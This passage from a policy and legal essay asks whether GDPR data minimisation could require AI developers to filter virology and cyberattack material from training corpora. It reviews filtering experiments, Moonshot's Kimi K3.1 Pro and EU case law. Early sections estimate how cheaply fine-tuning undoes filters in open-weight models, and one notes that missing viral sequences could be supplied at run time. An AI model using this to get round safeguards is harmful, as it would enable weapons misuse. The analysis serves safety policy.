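That estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a language model. Data may be the bigger obstacle for text, because laboratory methods, unlike protein sequences, are not collected in a public database. The estimate may also somewhat understate the cost of computation, because O'Brien and colleagues' models still showed some resistance at the end of the run. But ten times as much training would still cost only about $500.

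Filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard anyone has found for open-weight models, but researchers measure tamper resistance relative to other safeguards, most of which a few hundred steps of training can undo. At $50 for 10,000 steps, 300 steps would cost $1.50. A safeguard that lasts more than 30 times as long is a real improvement, but it still costs little to undo.

Relearning also takes much less training than learning from scratch, because a filtered protein model has already learned how proteins work in general and only has to learn what is specific to viruses. The largest filtered model caught up after at most 1.3 billion tokens of further training, about 0.4% of the 315 billion it had originally trained on.

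The cost of the same recovery rose with model size, from roughly $1 for 150 million parameters to $14 or $15 for 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than their biggest would cost between $47,000 and $79,000. This is a guess well beyond the data, but a cost that high would deter a curious amateur more than a government or a well-funded group.

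All of these figures are for models that an attacker can download. Developers usually publish specialised biology models, so the first premise is weak in the area where filtering separates the subjects best.

### Filters in published biology models

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open voluntarily left out viral data, and data filtering has become the usual safeguard for models of this kind. According to Maiwald and colleagues, ESM3-open's developers found that excluding this data made the model substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse on other proteins. This agrees with the ESM-2 results.

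The evidence on Evo 2 is less complete. James Black and colleagues trained it further on the excluded viral genomes, which improved some of its potentially dangerous capabilities. But no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the performance lost to filtering they recovered.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because the models needed data from a particular viral family to perform well on it. However, some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run. A user might be able to give such a model the missing viral sequences without training it, much as a user can paste a virology paper into a chatbot's prompt.

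### Cyberattack material in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot provides a rare example from a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights it published in November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

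Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to run code of its choice on the target. A version trained with the removed material included solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

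The removal therefore cancelled only a small part of the improvement since K3:

share of the gain removed = (90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17

The other five-sixths of the gain came from training that Moonshot considered safe to keep, or from attack material that it missed. Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis also show large gains. On one of them, CyberGym-E2E-AA, K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro scored 95% (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

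Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The removal may have met that modest goal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found the model about level with a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks. K3.1 Pro therefore did not exceed what closed models could already do, but it made that level of ability available to anyone who downloads it.

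This did not test a pretraining filter. The launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it started from K3's parameters and kept whatever security knowledge they contained. A filter applied from the start of pretraining might have removed more of that knowledge.

### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Maiwald and colleagues built their list of dangerous viruses by looking up each protein's species in a public taxonomy, and had to correct only about a dozen entries by hand. Code has no comparable labels, so cyberattack material would be harder to filter, even with a filter applied from the start. The same explanation of a memory error can teach a programmer to prevent it or to exploit it. Ben-Moshe's proposal to keep common mistakes and remove exploit techniques would therefore leave in the corpus the material an attacker learns first.

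To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do with unusual input, write a short program, and try again when it fails. Debugging ordinary software takes the same skills, so a developer could delete every document about exploits and still produce a model that was good at most of these steps.

Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because the model learns from its own attempts as well as from documents. A computer can check within seconds whether a program works, so the model can practise a coding task many thousands of times. Text filters do not stop it from acquiring skills this way. Weapons-related biology is harder to practise because checking an answer often takes a laboratory and days or weeks of work.

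A model that is good at general coding may not be good at hacking. Kimi K3 is a strong model overall, but it was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks when the British institute and its American counterpart tested it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be because Moonshot trained K3 partly on other models' answers. Those answers would probably contain little attack material. If so, removing such material from training data can hold a model back. But K3.1 Pro improved enormously even after Moonshot removed attack material, so the handicap may not last as general ability grows.

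Maier's account gives no general coding score for the version trained without the security material, so it is also unclear whether the removal made the model worse at coding. A developer could therefore argue that security material is necessary for writing secure software, and Moonshot's results would not settle the matter.

### Reasoning in place of missing knowledge

The overlap between hacking and programming raises a more general doubt about filtering. A model that reasons well enough might work out what the filter removed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, makes this easier to imagine. It describes general-purpose models that design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, without using a specialised biology model to generate the designs.

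In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote code to search for suitable shapes. Specialised models filled in the amino acids and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets. On a computer test of designing proteins around a given structure, a newer internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

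Filtering biology models may have limited effect, because even if every developer of a specialised protein model removed viral sequences from its training data, someone might get similar help from a general-purpose model trained on different data.

In these experiments, reasoning partly replaced a specialised tool, but the results do not show that it can replace knowledge. The GPT-6 models could still draw on knowledge of biology, mathematics, physics and chemistry, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results. The summary also notes that memorised answers may have raised some of the benchmark scores, and that the models are weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. In addition, the targets in the first experiment were well-studied human proteins, about which much has been written.

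Reasoning probably helps with some gaps in training data more than others. A model trained on chemistry can work out roughly which shapes will fit together, but it can't deduce which of several plausible mutations made a real virus spread faster if the answer depends on details of cells that nobody has fully described. That answer has to come from an experiment, and a model that wasn't trained on the result must find it or guess. Maiwald and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since training their models on other virus families was a poor substitute for data from the family in question. But those models cannot reason in words or run code, so the results are weak evidence of what GPT-6 could do with the same gap.

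A direct test would be to train a model as capable as GPT-6 twice from scratch, once with virology data and once without, and then let both versions reason at length about virology problems. No one has published such an experiment. The largest filtered model of known size in the studies so far, from O'Brien and colleagues, has 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. Training a model that large a second time to measure a filter would be very expensive. Until a developer does it, the evidence that filtering works comes from models too weak to work out the missing knowledge by reasoning.

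## Which parts of a training corpus are personal data

The second premise, that data protection law applies to hazardous text, depends on how much of that text is personal data. Under the usual reading, names and other details about people are personal data, but the technical content around them is not. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, lend some support to a wider reading, under which a text may be personal data about its author.

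### The definition, element by element

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A text is personal data only if it meets every part of this definition.

The phrase "any information" in the EU definition of personal data excludes almost nothing. The CJEU held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that it covers both facts and opinions, whether or not they are sensitive or private. Laboratory methods and viral genomes are information in this sense. Publishing text online does not take it outside the definition, although many American privacy laws exempt publicly available information.

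"Relating to" is a more demanding condition. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give examples of each. An employee record relates to the employee through its content. The value of a house describes the house, but it relates to the owner when someone uses it to calculate the owner's taxes. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan better routes also relate to the drivers, because the data reveal when each driver takes a break.

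Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, a street camera shows several people in black suits and several people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog, so that description identifies the person. Someone is "identifiable" if there are means of identifying them that somebody is reasonably likely to use. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it does not have to be zero.

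The same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), usually called SRB, the CJEU considered comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU's bank resolution authority, had sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with random codes in place of names. The Board could match the codes to names, so the comments were still personal data for the Board. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way of working out who wrote them.

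"Natural person" means a human being, not a company or an institute. The GDPR's preamble excludes the dead, although member states may make their own rules about them. A 1950s report on biological weapons whose authors have all died therefore contains no personal data about them, though their deaths do not make the report less hazardous.

This definition looks fairly settled. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would have amended it, but the member states' draft drops the change, according to *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen, 2026).

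### Mixed datasets

Every large corpus mixes personal data with other material, and so do most documents in it. Under the EDPB's draft on web scraping, the GDPR applies to the personal data in such a mixture. The EDPB goes further in its draft on anonymisation, adopted the same day, where it says an organisation should treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, and therefore as subject to the GDPR, unless it handles the personal and anonymous parts separately.

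A supporter of the proposal could try to use the stricter version to argue that a viral genome may come under the GDPR if the same corpus contains somebody's email address. The argument would be that developers train on the corpus as a single body of text.

This argument probably fails. The stricter passage is about records of individuals, where a technique has anonymised some people but not others, and a viral genome was never such a record. Even under the stricter version, the minimisation rule requires only that *personal data* be limited to what is necessary. A developer may have to run the whole corpus through GDPR procedures without the genome becoming personal data. If that caused trouble, the developer could separate the personal data from the rest of the corpus before training, which would take the genome outside the law again.

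### Four test documents

The table applies the usual reading to four documents that a developer might want to remove for safety reasons.

| Document | Personal data | What remains without the names |
|---|---|---|
| Virology paper with named authors | Names, employers and contact details of the authors; names in the acknowledgements and references; details of any patients | The method, the results and any genetic sequences |
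| Bare viral genome | None | The whole genome |
| Pseudonymous blog post describing a software flaw | The pseudonym and anything the post reveals about its author | The description of the flaw, and perhaps clues to the author's identity |
| List of laboratory staff with home addresses | The whole list | Addresses and job titles, which still identify most of the staff |

Removing the personal data from the virology paper takes more than deleting the byline. The authors may thank a colleague for a sample, cite their own earlier work, or describe a patient by age, occupation and village, which could identify the patient without a name. A careful editor could remove all this, but it would hardly hinder someone who wanted to misuse the paper, because repeating the experiment does not require these personal details.

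The viral genome is the simplest case, though whether it is personal data depends on who holds it. A hospital that sequenced the virus from a patient's sample may be able to match the sequence to that patient, so for the hospital it may be personal data about the patient's infection. A developer who downloads the same sequence without the hospital's records normally cannot make that match. Public databases often list the scientists who submitted a sequence and where they collected the sample, but a developer can delete those details without changing the sequence.

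The blogger's pseudonym is probably personal data even if nobody knows the blogger's real name, because it connects everything the blogger has written under it. The EDPB gives a similar example of an advertising company that knows web users only by pseudonyms derived from their devices. The users are identifiable because the company can still tell them apart and show them different adverts.

Deleting the pseudonym may not make the post anonymous, because the author might mention a former employer, a conference talk or a quarrel with the company that makes the software. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such clues easier to find and combine, and recommends that organisations periodically check whether anonymous data are still anonymous. However, the dangerous part of the post, which explains how a program mishandles a certain input, is about the program rather than the author.

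The staff list is different because the hazard comes from the personal data. Someone could use the list to threaten or bribe a scientist at home. Removing only the names would leave most of that danger, since an address and a job title usually point to one person. If the developer also removed the addresses, little would remain except the number of staff and their roles, and most of the danger would be gone.

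On this reading, the law covers all of the staff list and none of the genome. In the other two documents, it covers details about people, most of which an attacker does not need.

### The case for a wider reading

The best argument for treating more of the virology paper and the blog post as personal data comes from a dispute over an accountancy exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the exam four times and then asked the body that ran it for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data. The Irish data protection commissioner agreed with the exam body.

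The CJEU held that Nowak's exam answers were personal data because they reflected his knowledge and competence, the examiners used them to evaluate his professional abilities, and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession. The Court added that the same was true of open-book exams, such as the one Nowak had failed.

The case is useful to the proposal because the Court found that the answers related to Nowak even though their subject, accounting, was technical. A virology paper also reflects what its authors know and how well they reason, and universities look at publications when hiring.

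The bank case seems to go further. The EDPS had concluded that the comments sent to Deloitte related to their authors because they expressed the authors' views. The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that the EDPS should also have examined the comments' content, purpose and effect. The CJEU overturned that ruling, holding that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are "necessarily closely linked to that person". It also read the Nowak judgment as finding that an examiner's comments on a script relate to both the examiner and the candidate.

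The Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* summarises the holding as "Opinions are inherently personal data". The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, and Nowak's case arose under the directive that the GDPR replaced. But the Court regards the three definitions of personal data as essentially identical and interprets them the same way, so both judgments apply to AI developers.

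The proposal depends on the claim that a signed virology paper is personal data in its entirety. This follows if a text expresses its author's thinking and whatever expresses a person's thinking relates to that person. A developer would then have to show that the method described in the paper was necessary for the developer's purpose, just as it would for the authors' telephone numbers.

### Why a laboratory method is probably not covered

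The main reason to resist that step is the CJEU's reasoning in Nowak. The Court explained that an exam aims to establish how well a particular person performs, unlike a representative survey, which aims to obtain information that does not depend on the person who provides it.

A paper on a virology experiment resembles the survey. The authors describe their method so that any other laboratory can repeat it and get the same result. A developer who trains a model on the paper is not assessing the authors either. A university that used the paper to choose between job candidates might well be processing information about the authors, but that is a different use by a different organisation.

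The CJEU also did not have to decide in the bank case where opinion ends and technical information begins, because both sides accepted that the comments were personal opinions. The temperature at which a scientist incubated a culture is not an opinion, but a paper's closing discussion may contain opinions, such as doubt about a rival's results, and those sentences could be personal data. A scientist's advice about which steps tend to fail and what to try next is harder to classify, because it mixes fact with personal judgement. A novice may need that advice more than the published method.

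Opponents of the wider reading can also cite the CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). Three applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal notes in which officials had recorded their details and explained how the law applied to them. The Court held that details such as name, date of birth and religion were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not, even though it might contain personal data.

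Part of the reasoning was that the right of access lets people check that information about them is correct and lawfully processed, according to a summary in the Asylum Law Database. An applicant cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy, so a right to see it would amount to a right of access to administrative documents. The applicants were entitled only to the data about themselves, including any in the analysis. The extract in *Joined Cases C 141/12 and C 372/12c*, from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, confirms that a full and intelligible summary of that data was enough.

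If a legal analysis of one person's application is not personal data about that person, it seems odd to treat a method for growing a virus as personal data about anyone. But the comparison is imperfect, because the applicants were the subjects of the analysis and the Court was not asked whether it was personal data about the official who wrote it. Someone who favours the wider reading could therefore accept the judgment and still argue that a paper relates to its author.

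The YS judgment was also controversial. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, argued that the Court's restriction was wrong and that the GDPR, then still in preparation, should correct it. The GDPR kept essentially the same definition, and the Court's judgment in the bank case does not mention YS, so it is uncertain how much weight the Court would give YS today. In YS, the Court did not treat the whole note as personal data just because parts of it were, and that approach still fits the EDPB's draft on scraping.

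Another problem with the wider reading is that it would apply to nearly everything people write, since a recipe, a film review and a knitting pattern all express somebody's thinking. The Court has a reason to read the law this broadly for opinions, because people have an interest in controlling how others use their views. That interest is much weaker for a list of reagents. The better reading is probably that a technical paper contains personal data about its authors, including some of their opinions, but that the method itself is not personal data.

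### Whether removing the names is enough

If that is right, a developer can remove the personal data and still train on the method. This is the strongest objection to the second premise, although removing a name does not always make a text anonymous.

Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. On the usual reading, a laboratory method does not relate to a person, so it is anonymous however easily someone could find out who devised it.

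The first question does not rule out an opinion as personal data, so the answer depends on the second, whether its author can be identified. Deleting the author's name achieves little if the text is already online, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original with the name on it. The EDPB counts a web search among the possible means of identification. It also warns against assuming that people lack the motivation to identify someone, so a developer could not simply reply that nobody would bother. The CJEU took a similar approach to an EU press release that described a person without naming them. As it recalled in the bank case, it had examined whether readers could identify the person by combining the press release with information on the internet.

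The EDPB's draft also sets out three technical tests:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of details relating to one individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data to other information about the same individual.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is specific to one individual and could affect that person's rights and interests, unless general knowledge would have supported the same conclusion.

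Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. A signed opinion piece with the signature removed would probably fail the first two, because its wording is unique and a copy exists elsewhere under the author's name. The tests could still change, because they come from a consultation draft. The public could comment on it until October 30, 2026, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that helped lead the drafting.

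Supporters of the proposal could reply that if a court adopted the wider reading and treated the whole virology paper as an expression of its authors' thinking, removing their names would not be enough, because the paper would still be easy to find.

But the developer could instead use a language model to restate the method in new words, combine it with accounts from other papers, and leave out the authors' opinions. The result would match no published text and express nobody's views. The EDPB gives the example of the statement "Green is a popular colour", which is anonymous even if someone infers from it that a man called Connor likes green. A statement about how long a virus survives on steel is anonymous for the same reason. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB recommends replacing real data with synthetic data where feasible.

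Rewriting text costs money, so a developer with little interest in virology might delete the papers instead. The law would then have encouraged a safer corpus only as a side effect. A developer that wanted its model to know virology could pay for the rewriting, and the rewritten text might be easier to learn from than the original papers.

### Personal data in the trained model

A trained model can also contain personal data. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Authorities have to assess anonymity separately for each model.

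Neither condition concerns technical knowledge, so a model could pass both and still explain in detail how to grow a dangerous virus. A model could also fail for outputting a laboratory director's telephone number, even if it had no knowledge of virology.

The anonymisation draft offers a way to check whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's data. Suppose the process that produced the version under examination is run twice, once on the original data and once on a copy with everything about a man called John Smith removed. The EDPB compares what someone could conclude about Smith from each result. If a conclusion can be drawn equally well from both, it does not come from Smith's data.

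Training a model is one such process. The filtering experiments made a similar comparison, but they removed a subject and tested knowledge of it, whereas the EDPB's comparison removes a person and tests what someone could infer about that person. Removing one virologist's personal details might change every answer about the virologist without changing any about viruses.

Data minimisation applies while the developer is collecting personal data and training on them, even if the finished model is anonymous and retains none. The duty covers only the personal data in the corpus and does not extend to the model's knowledge of virology.

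### Errors in personal-data filters

Personal data is difficult to find in a large corpus, partly because many kinds have no fixed format that software could recognise. The EDPB acknowledges that a developer may struggle to determine exactly which personal data a scraped dataset contains and whom it concerns.

*GDPR & AI*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, describes some of the difficulties of filtering out personal data. A filter has to determine whether a word is a name, whether it belongs to a real or a fictional person, and whether that person is alive. One filter designed to remove a certain identifier also removed numerical coordinates that an AI model needed to learn geometry. The submission is reasonable evidence that such mistakes happen, but it gives no error rates and argues for a looser interpretation of data minimisation.

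These filters would make many mistakes on biology texts. The Epstein–Barr virus is named after two scientists, both now dead, and a crude name filter could delete their surnames from every page about the virus. A chemical's catalogue number can look like a telephone number. A name filter might also miss a patient whom a paper describes in detail but does not name.

A developer could tune the filter to make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still select the wrong text for safety purposes. It would remove biographies and staff pages but keep a bare genome and an unsigned laboratory protocol. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, by contrast, searched for biological terms.

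According to the lobbying submission, personal data are typically a small fraction of training data, such as biographies on Wikipedia, job titles on professional websites and newspaper commentary about living people. That estimate assumes the usual reading of "personal data". Under the wider reading, most of a corpus would be personal data, and filtering it all out would leave very little to train on.

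Developers could measure how much personal data and hazardous material overlap by running a personal-data detector on the documents that a biology filter removes. The share of documents containing personal data might well be high, because scientific papers nearly always name their authors. To test the second premise, developers would also have to count how many of the dangerous passages themselves contain personal data.

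## Purpose, relevance and necessity

The third premise is that hazardous text is not relevant or necessary to the purpose of training. Even if a court adopted the wider reading and treated a whole virology paper as personal data, a developer could still keep the paper if training required it. Whether training requires it depends on what the developer says the model is for.

### Three requirements and one purpose

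*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022) explains how relevance and adequacy differ in practice. Relevance prevents an organisation from collecting data for the sake of it or for undisclosed purposes. Adequacy sometimes requires more data, for example when a dataset includes too few people from a group to support conclusions about them.

Supporters of the proposal would rely on relevance and necessity, but a developer could use adequacy to resist it. A company whose model answers medical questions might say that a corpus without virology would be inadequate. CIPL makes a similar argument about hiring software, whose training data may need to include information about race and gender so that the developer can prevent bias. The comparison is imperfect because adequacy is a requirement for personal data only, and the medical model needs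 facts about viruses rather than people.

Necessity is the hardest requirement to meet. The EDPB's draft on scraping asks whether the processing will achieve its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective. These questions apply to "legitimate interest", the legal basis that private developers usually rely on, and courts examine them together with data minimisation. "Less intrusive" means less intrusive for the people whose data the developer uses. Instructions for growing a pathogen intrude on nobody's privacy, so the answer to the second question does not depend on how dangerous a document is.

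These requirements are stricter when the purpose is narrow. CIPL describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted the medical records of every active patient at the centres taking part in a prostate cancer research project. The CNIL, the French supervisory authority, refused because most of the patients did not have prostate cancer and the scale of the request was unnecessary for the stated purpose. If the company had been studying human health in general, it could have justified requesting the same records much more easily.

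### A purpose that covers almost everything

The developer of a general-purpose model has an even broader purpose. If the aim is a model that can help with any subject, nearly any readable text is relevant. A knitting pattern helps the model answer questions about knitting, and a virology paper helps it answer questions about viruses. CIPL argues that some uses become apparent only as the model matures, and that developers cannot always predict which data will matter.

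That argument is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, which CIPL acknowledges is partly meant to stop organisations from processing data "just in case". CIPL also reports the ICO's view that organisations should not process extra data merely because it might be useful later. CIPL responds that pretraining deserves more flexibility than later stages, particularly if the developer has appropriate safeguards.

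The purpose must also be lawful, according to the EDPB, so a developer could not justify training on a bioweapons manual by saying it wants to help people make bioweapons. But it could state a lawful purpose, such as answering questions about infectious disease, and much of the same text would be useful for that.

In paragraph 50 of its draft, the EDPB addresses developers who have not yet decided exactly how people will use a general-purpose model. It recommends that they state the objective of the work, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. It does not ask them to describe their purposes by subject, so a company could follow this advice fully without revealing whether it wants the model to cover virology. The paragraph also gives three examples of interests that may be legitimate, one of which is improving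 threat detection in information systems. Text about cyberattacks is plainly relevant to that interest.

### What the EDPB expects developers to leave out

Developers with a broad purpose must still select their data. In paragraphs 35 to 38 of the draft, the EDPB accepts large training sets, but besides the filters already described, it wants developers to define precise collection criteria, make an inventory of the data, and leave out websites that use technical measures to oppose scraping. Paragraph 52 adds that narrowing the criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial to meeting the necessity condition.

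These criteria can include a page's topic. One of the EDPB's examples of targeted scraping is a scraper that collects only pages on a specific topic. A developer could equally instruct a scraper to skip a topic, so the draft supports the view that content limits are feasible.

The EDPB's guidance gives much less support to the view that developers must remove hazardous knowledge. Under minimisation, the EDPB suggests excluding certain kinds of information about people, such as bank transactions and locations, and websites likely to contain such information. The only other exclusion it suggests is for websites that object to scraping. It also asks developers to filter out a category only where they do not need it. A developer building a fraud detector could therefore keep bank transactions, and by the same logic a developer who wants a model to know virology could keep virology material.

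### Schrems and Mousse

Two CJEU judgments better support limits on content. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems challenged Meta's use of personal data for advertising on Facebook. He had accepted Meta's 2018 EU terms of service and said he regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people. The CJEU held that a social network cannot target advertisements using all the personal data it obtains "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type", as SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024) summarises the ruling.

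The wording about types of data is the part most useful to the proposal. Knowing more about a user presumably helps Meta choose advertisements, so nearly all of the data had some use, but the CJEU still required Meta to distinguish between types. A supporter could argue that a developer makes the same mistake by copying the web without distinguishing a recipe from a weapons protocol.

In the other case, the association Mousse complained to the CNIL that the French railway company SNCF Connect required customers who bought tickets online to say whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The CJEU's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), reports that the Court found customers' titles "not objectively indispensable", particularly where the purpose is to personalise commercial communication. A title helps to personalise a letter, but a company can sell a ticket and write to the customer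 without it. A court can therefore decide what data is necessary for the purpose a controller has chosen, and a developer who claims that virology data is necessary should expect to have to justify that claim.

However, both judgments concern data that a company collected from its own customers for a fairly narrow purpose. It is much harder to tell what a general-purpose model would lose without virology than whether a train can run without its passengers' titles. The types of data in Schrems are also types of information about a person, such as sexual orientation, rather than subjects of documents, so a developer could apply the judgment to its corpus by removing sensitive details about people while keeping every laboratory method.

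### When a developer's own rules forbid weapons work

Another argument for content limits relies on the developer's own policies. Suppose a developer's terms of use forbid customers from using its model to develop weapons, and the developer trains the model to refuse such requests. The developer has then excluded weapons assistance from the model's purpose. Text that helps only with weapons does not serve the remaining purpose, so it is neither relevant nor necessary. This argument is appealing because the authority can rely on the developer's own exclusions instead of deciding what AI is for.

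The difficulty is finding text that helps only with weapons. A filter removes text about a whole subject, which is broader than the activity the terms of use forbid. A paper on how a virus spreads could help an attacker, but it could also help a hospital control an outbreak or a laboratory develop a vaccine. People who defend against attacks need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, has to recognise dangerous sequences.

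The weakest reply a developer might give is that a model must know something about weapons to refuse to help with them. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained with the stricter token filtering refused medical questions more often than an unfiltered model did, although document filtering worked poorly. Even if a model needs examples of dangerous requests, the developer can supply a small, carefully chosen set in a later stage of training, so the need to refuse would not justify keeping thousands of virology papers in the pretraining corpus.

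Medicine and defence are better reasons for keeping most virology, but they do not justify keeping all of it. Complete instructions for making and releasing a particular weapon would add little to the work of a doctor or a vaccine researcher. The argument from the developer's own rules seems sound for such text, if the text contains any personal data. The argument would support a much narrower filter than O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, which removed more than 8% of the documents.

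The argument also creates a bad incentive. A developer with strict terms of use would have a narrower purpose, and therefore a stronger duty to delete, than one whose terms don't cover weapons. A company could weaken its duty by allowing vetted defence laboratories to use the model for weapons research.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta's training data

In 2025, a German court considered necessity in AI training. Meta had announced in April that it would train its AI on public posts and comments by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on May 23, the day after the hearing, and Meta began training on May 27.

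The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on users' interactions with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to show that each item of data was necessary and had not done so for such a large collection. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the court had no doubt that the training required large amounts of data, which nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and it found no equally effective but less intrusive means. It also reasoned that legitimate interest can in principle justify AI training, and that requirements nobody could meet would defeat that principle.

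This approach makes the third premise harder to defend. If a developer only has to justify the dataset as a whole, a few thousand unnecessary virology papers among hundreds of millions of documents make no difference. But the court left some room for arguments about categories of data. It considered the suggestion that necessity should depend on the kind of data, with developers avoiding personal data where possible, and found that Meta had addressed this by removing identifying details. By the court's account, the Hamburg supervisory authority accepted in principle that the training was necessary, and had doubts only about especially intrusive data such as credit card numbers and number plates.

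The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch thinks the court misunderstood what Meta was building. Her paper *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) points out that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training. The judgment describes an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays, draft text and take account of regional customs. It is hard to see why an assistant for planning holidays would need virology data, but the need is much easier to justify for a general-purpose model that other companies can adapt for their own uses. If the association had objected to a particular subject, the court would have had to decide which description of Meta's product to use.

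The court also cited recital 105 in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which recognises that developers train large generative models on vast amounts of text, images and other data. According to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), the court inferred from this that lawmakers did not regard such training as fundamentally unlawful under the GDPR. The court cited the recital when discussing sensitive data, such as health information. The recital supports training on large volumes of data, but does not show that a developer needs text on every subject.

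The law firm Freshfields expects the ruling to influence courts in other EU countries. Pesch calls the reasoning "fundamentally flawed" and criticises the court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and a one-page press release from the Irish supervisory authority. In these urgent proceedings, Meta also only had to show that its claims were more likely true than not, and the parties can still bring a full case. The ruling is even less useful for hazardous knowledge, because it concerned social media posts. Scientific papers are more likely to enter a corpus through web scraping, which the court noted would intrude considerably more on people's rights.

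### CIPL's five steps

CIPL, which belongs to the law firm Hunton and receives funding from more than 85 companies, proposes a more structured approach. An organisation should define its purpose and how it will measure success, consider less intrusive alternatives, and show that it needs the amount of data it has chosen. It should then limit how long it keeps the data and make someone responsible for reviewing these decisions.

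CIPL wants regulators to apply the steps flexibly. In its view, the rule sets no limit on quantity and permits extra data if the benefits outweigh the risks to data subjects. But CIPL approves of large datasets "provided that each data point serves a legitimate and necessary purpose". As worded, this condition is stricter than the Cologne ruling and close to the standard that the consumer association proposed. No developer could show that every document in a web corpus meets it, and CIPL probably does not mean it literally.

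The third step is to determine how a smaller dataset would affect the results and whether the benefits of more data level off. Experiments can establish both, but only for the measure of success chosen in the first step.

### Necessity as a calculation

Computer scientists have turned this question into a formal test. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, define minimisation as finding the smallest part of a dataset that still trains a nearly equally good model. They wrote the definition for tables of data, in which an algorithm can delete individual entries. Adapted to a corpus of documents, it becomes

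minimise |S| subject to E(S) − E(D) ≤ m

where D is the full corpus, S is the part the developer keeps, |S| is its size, E is the error of a model trained on that text, and m is the largest acceptable increase in error.

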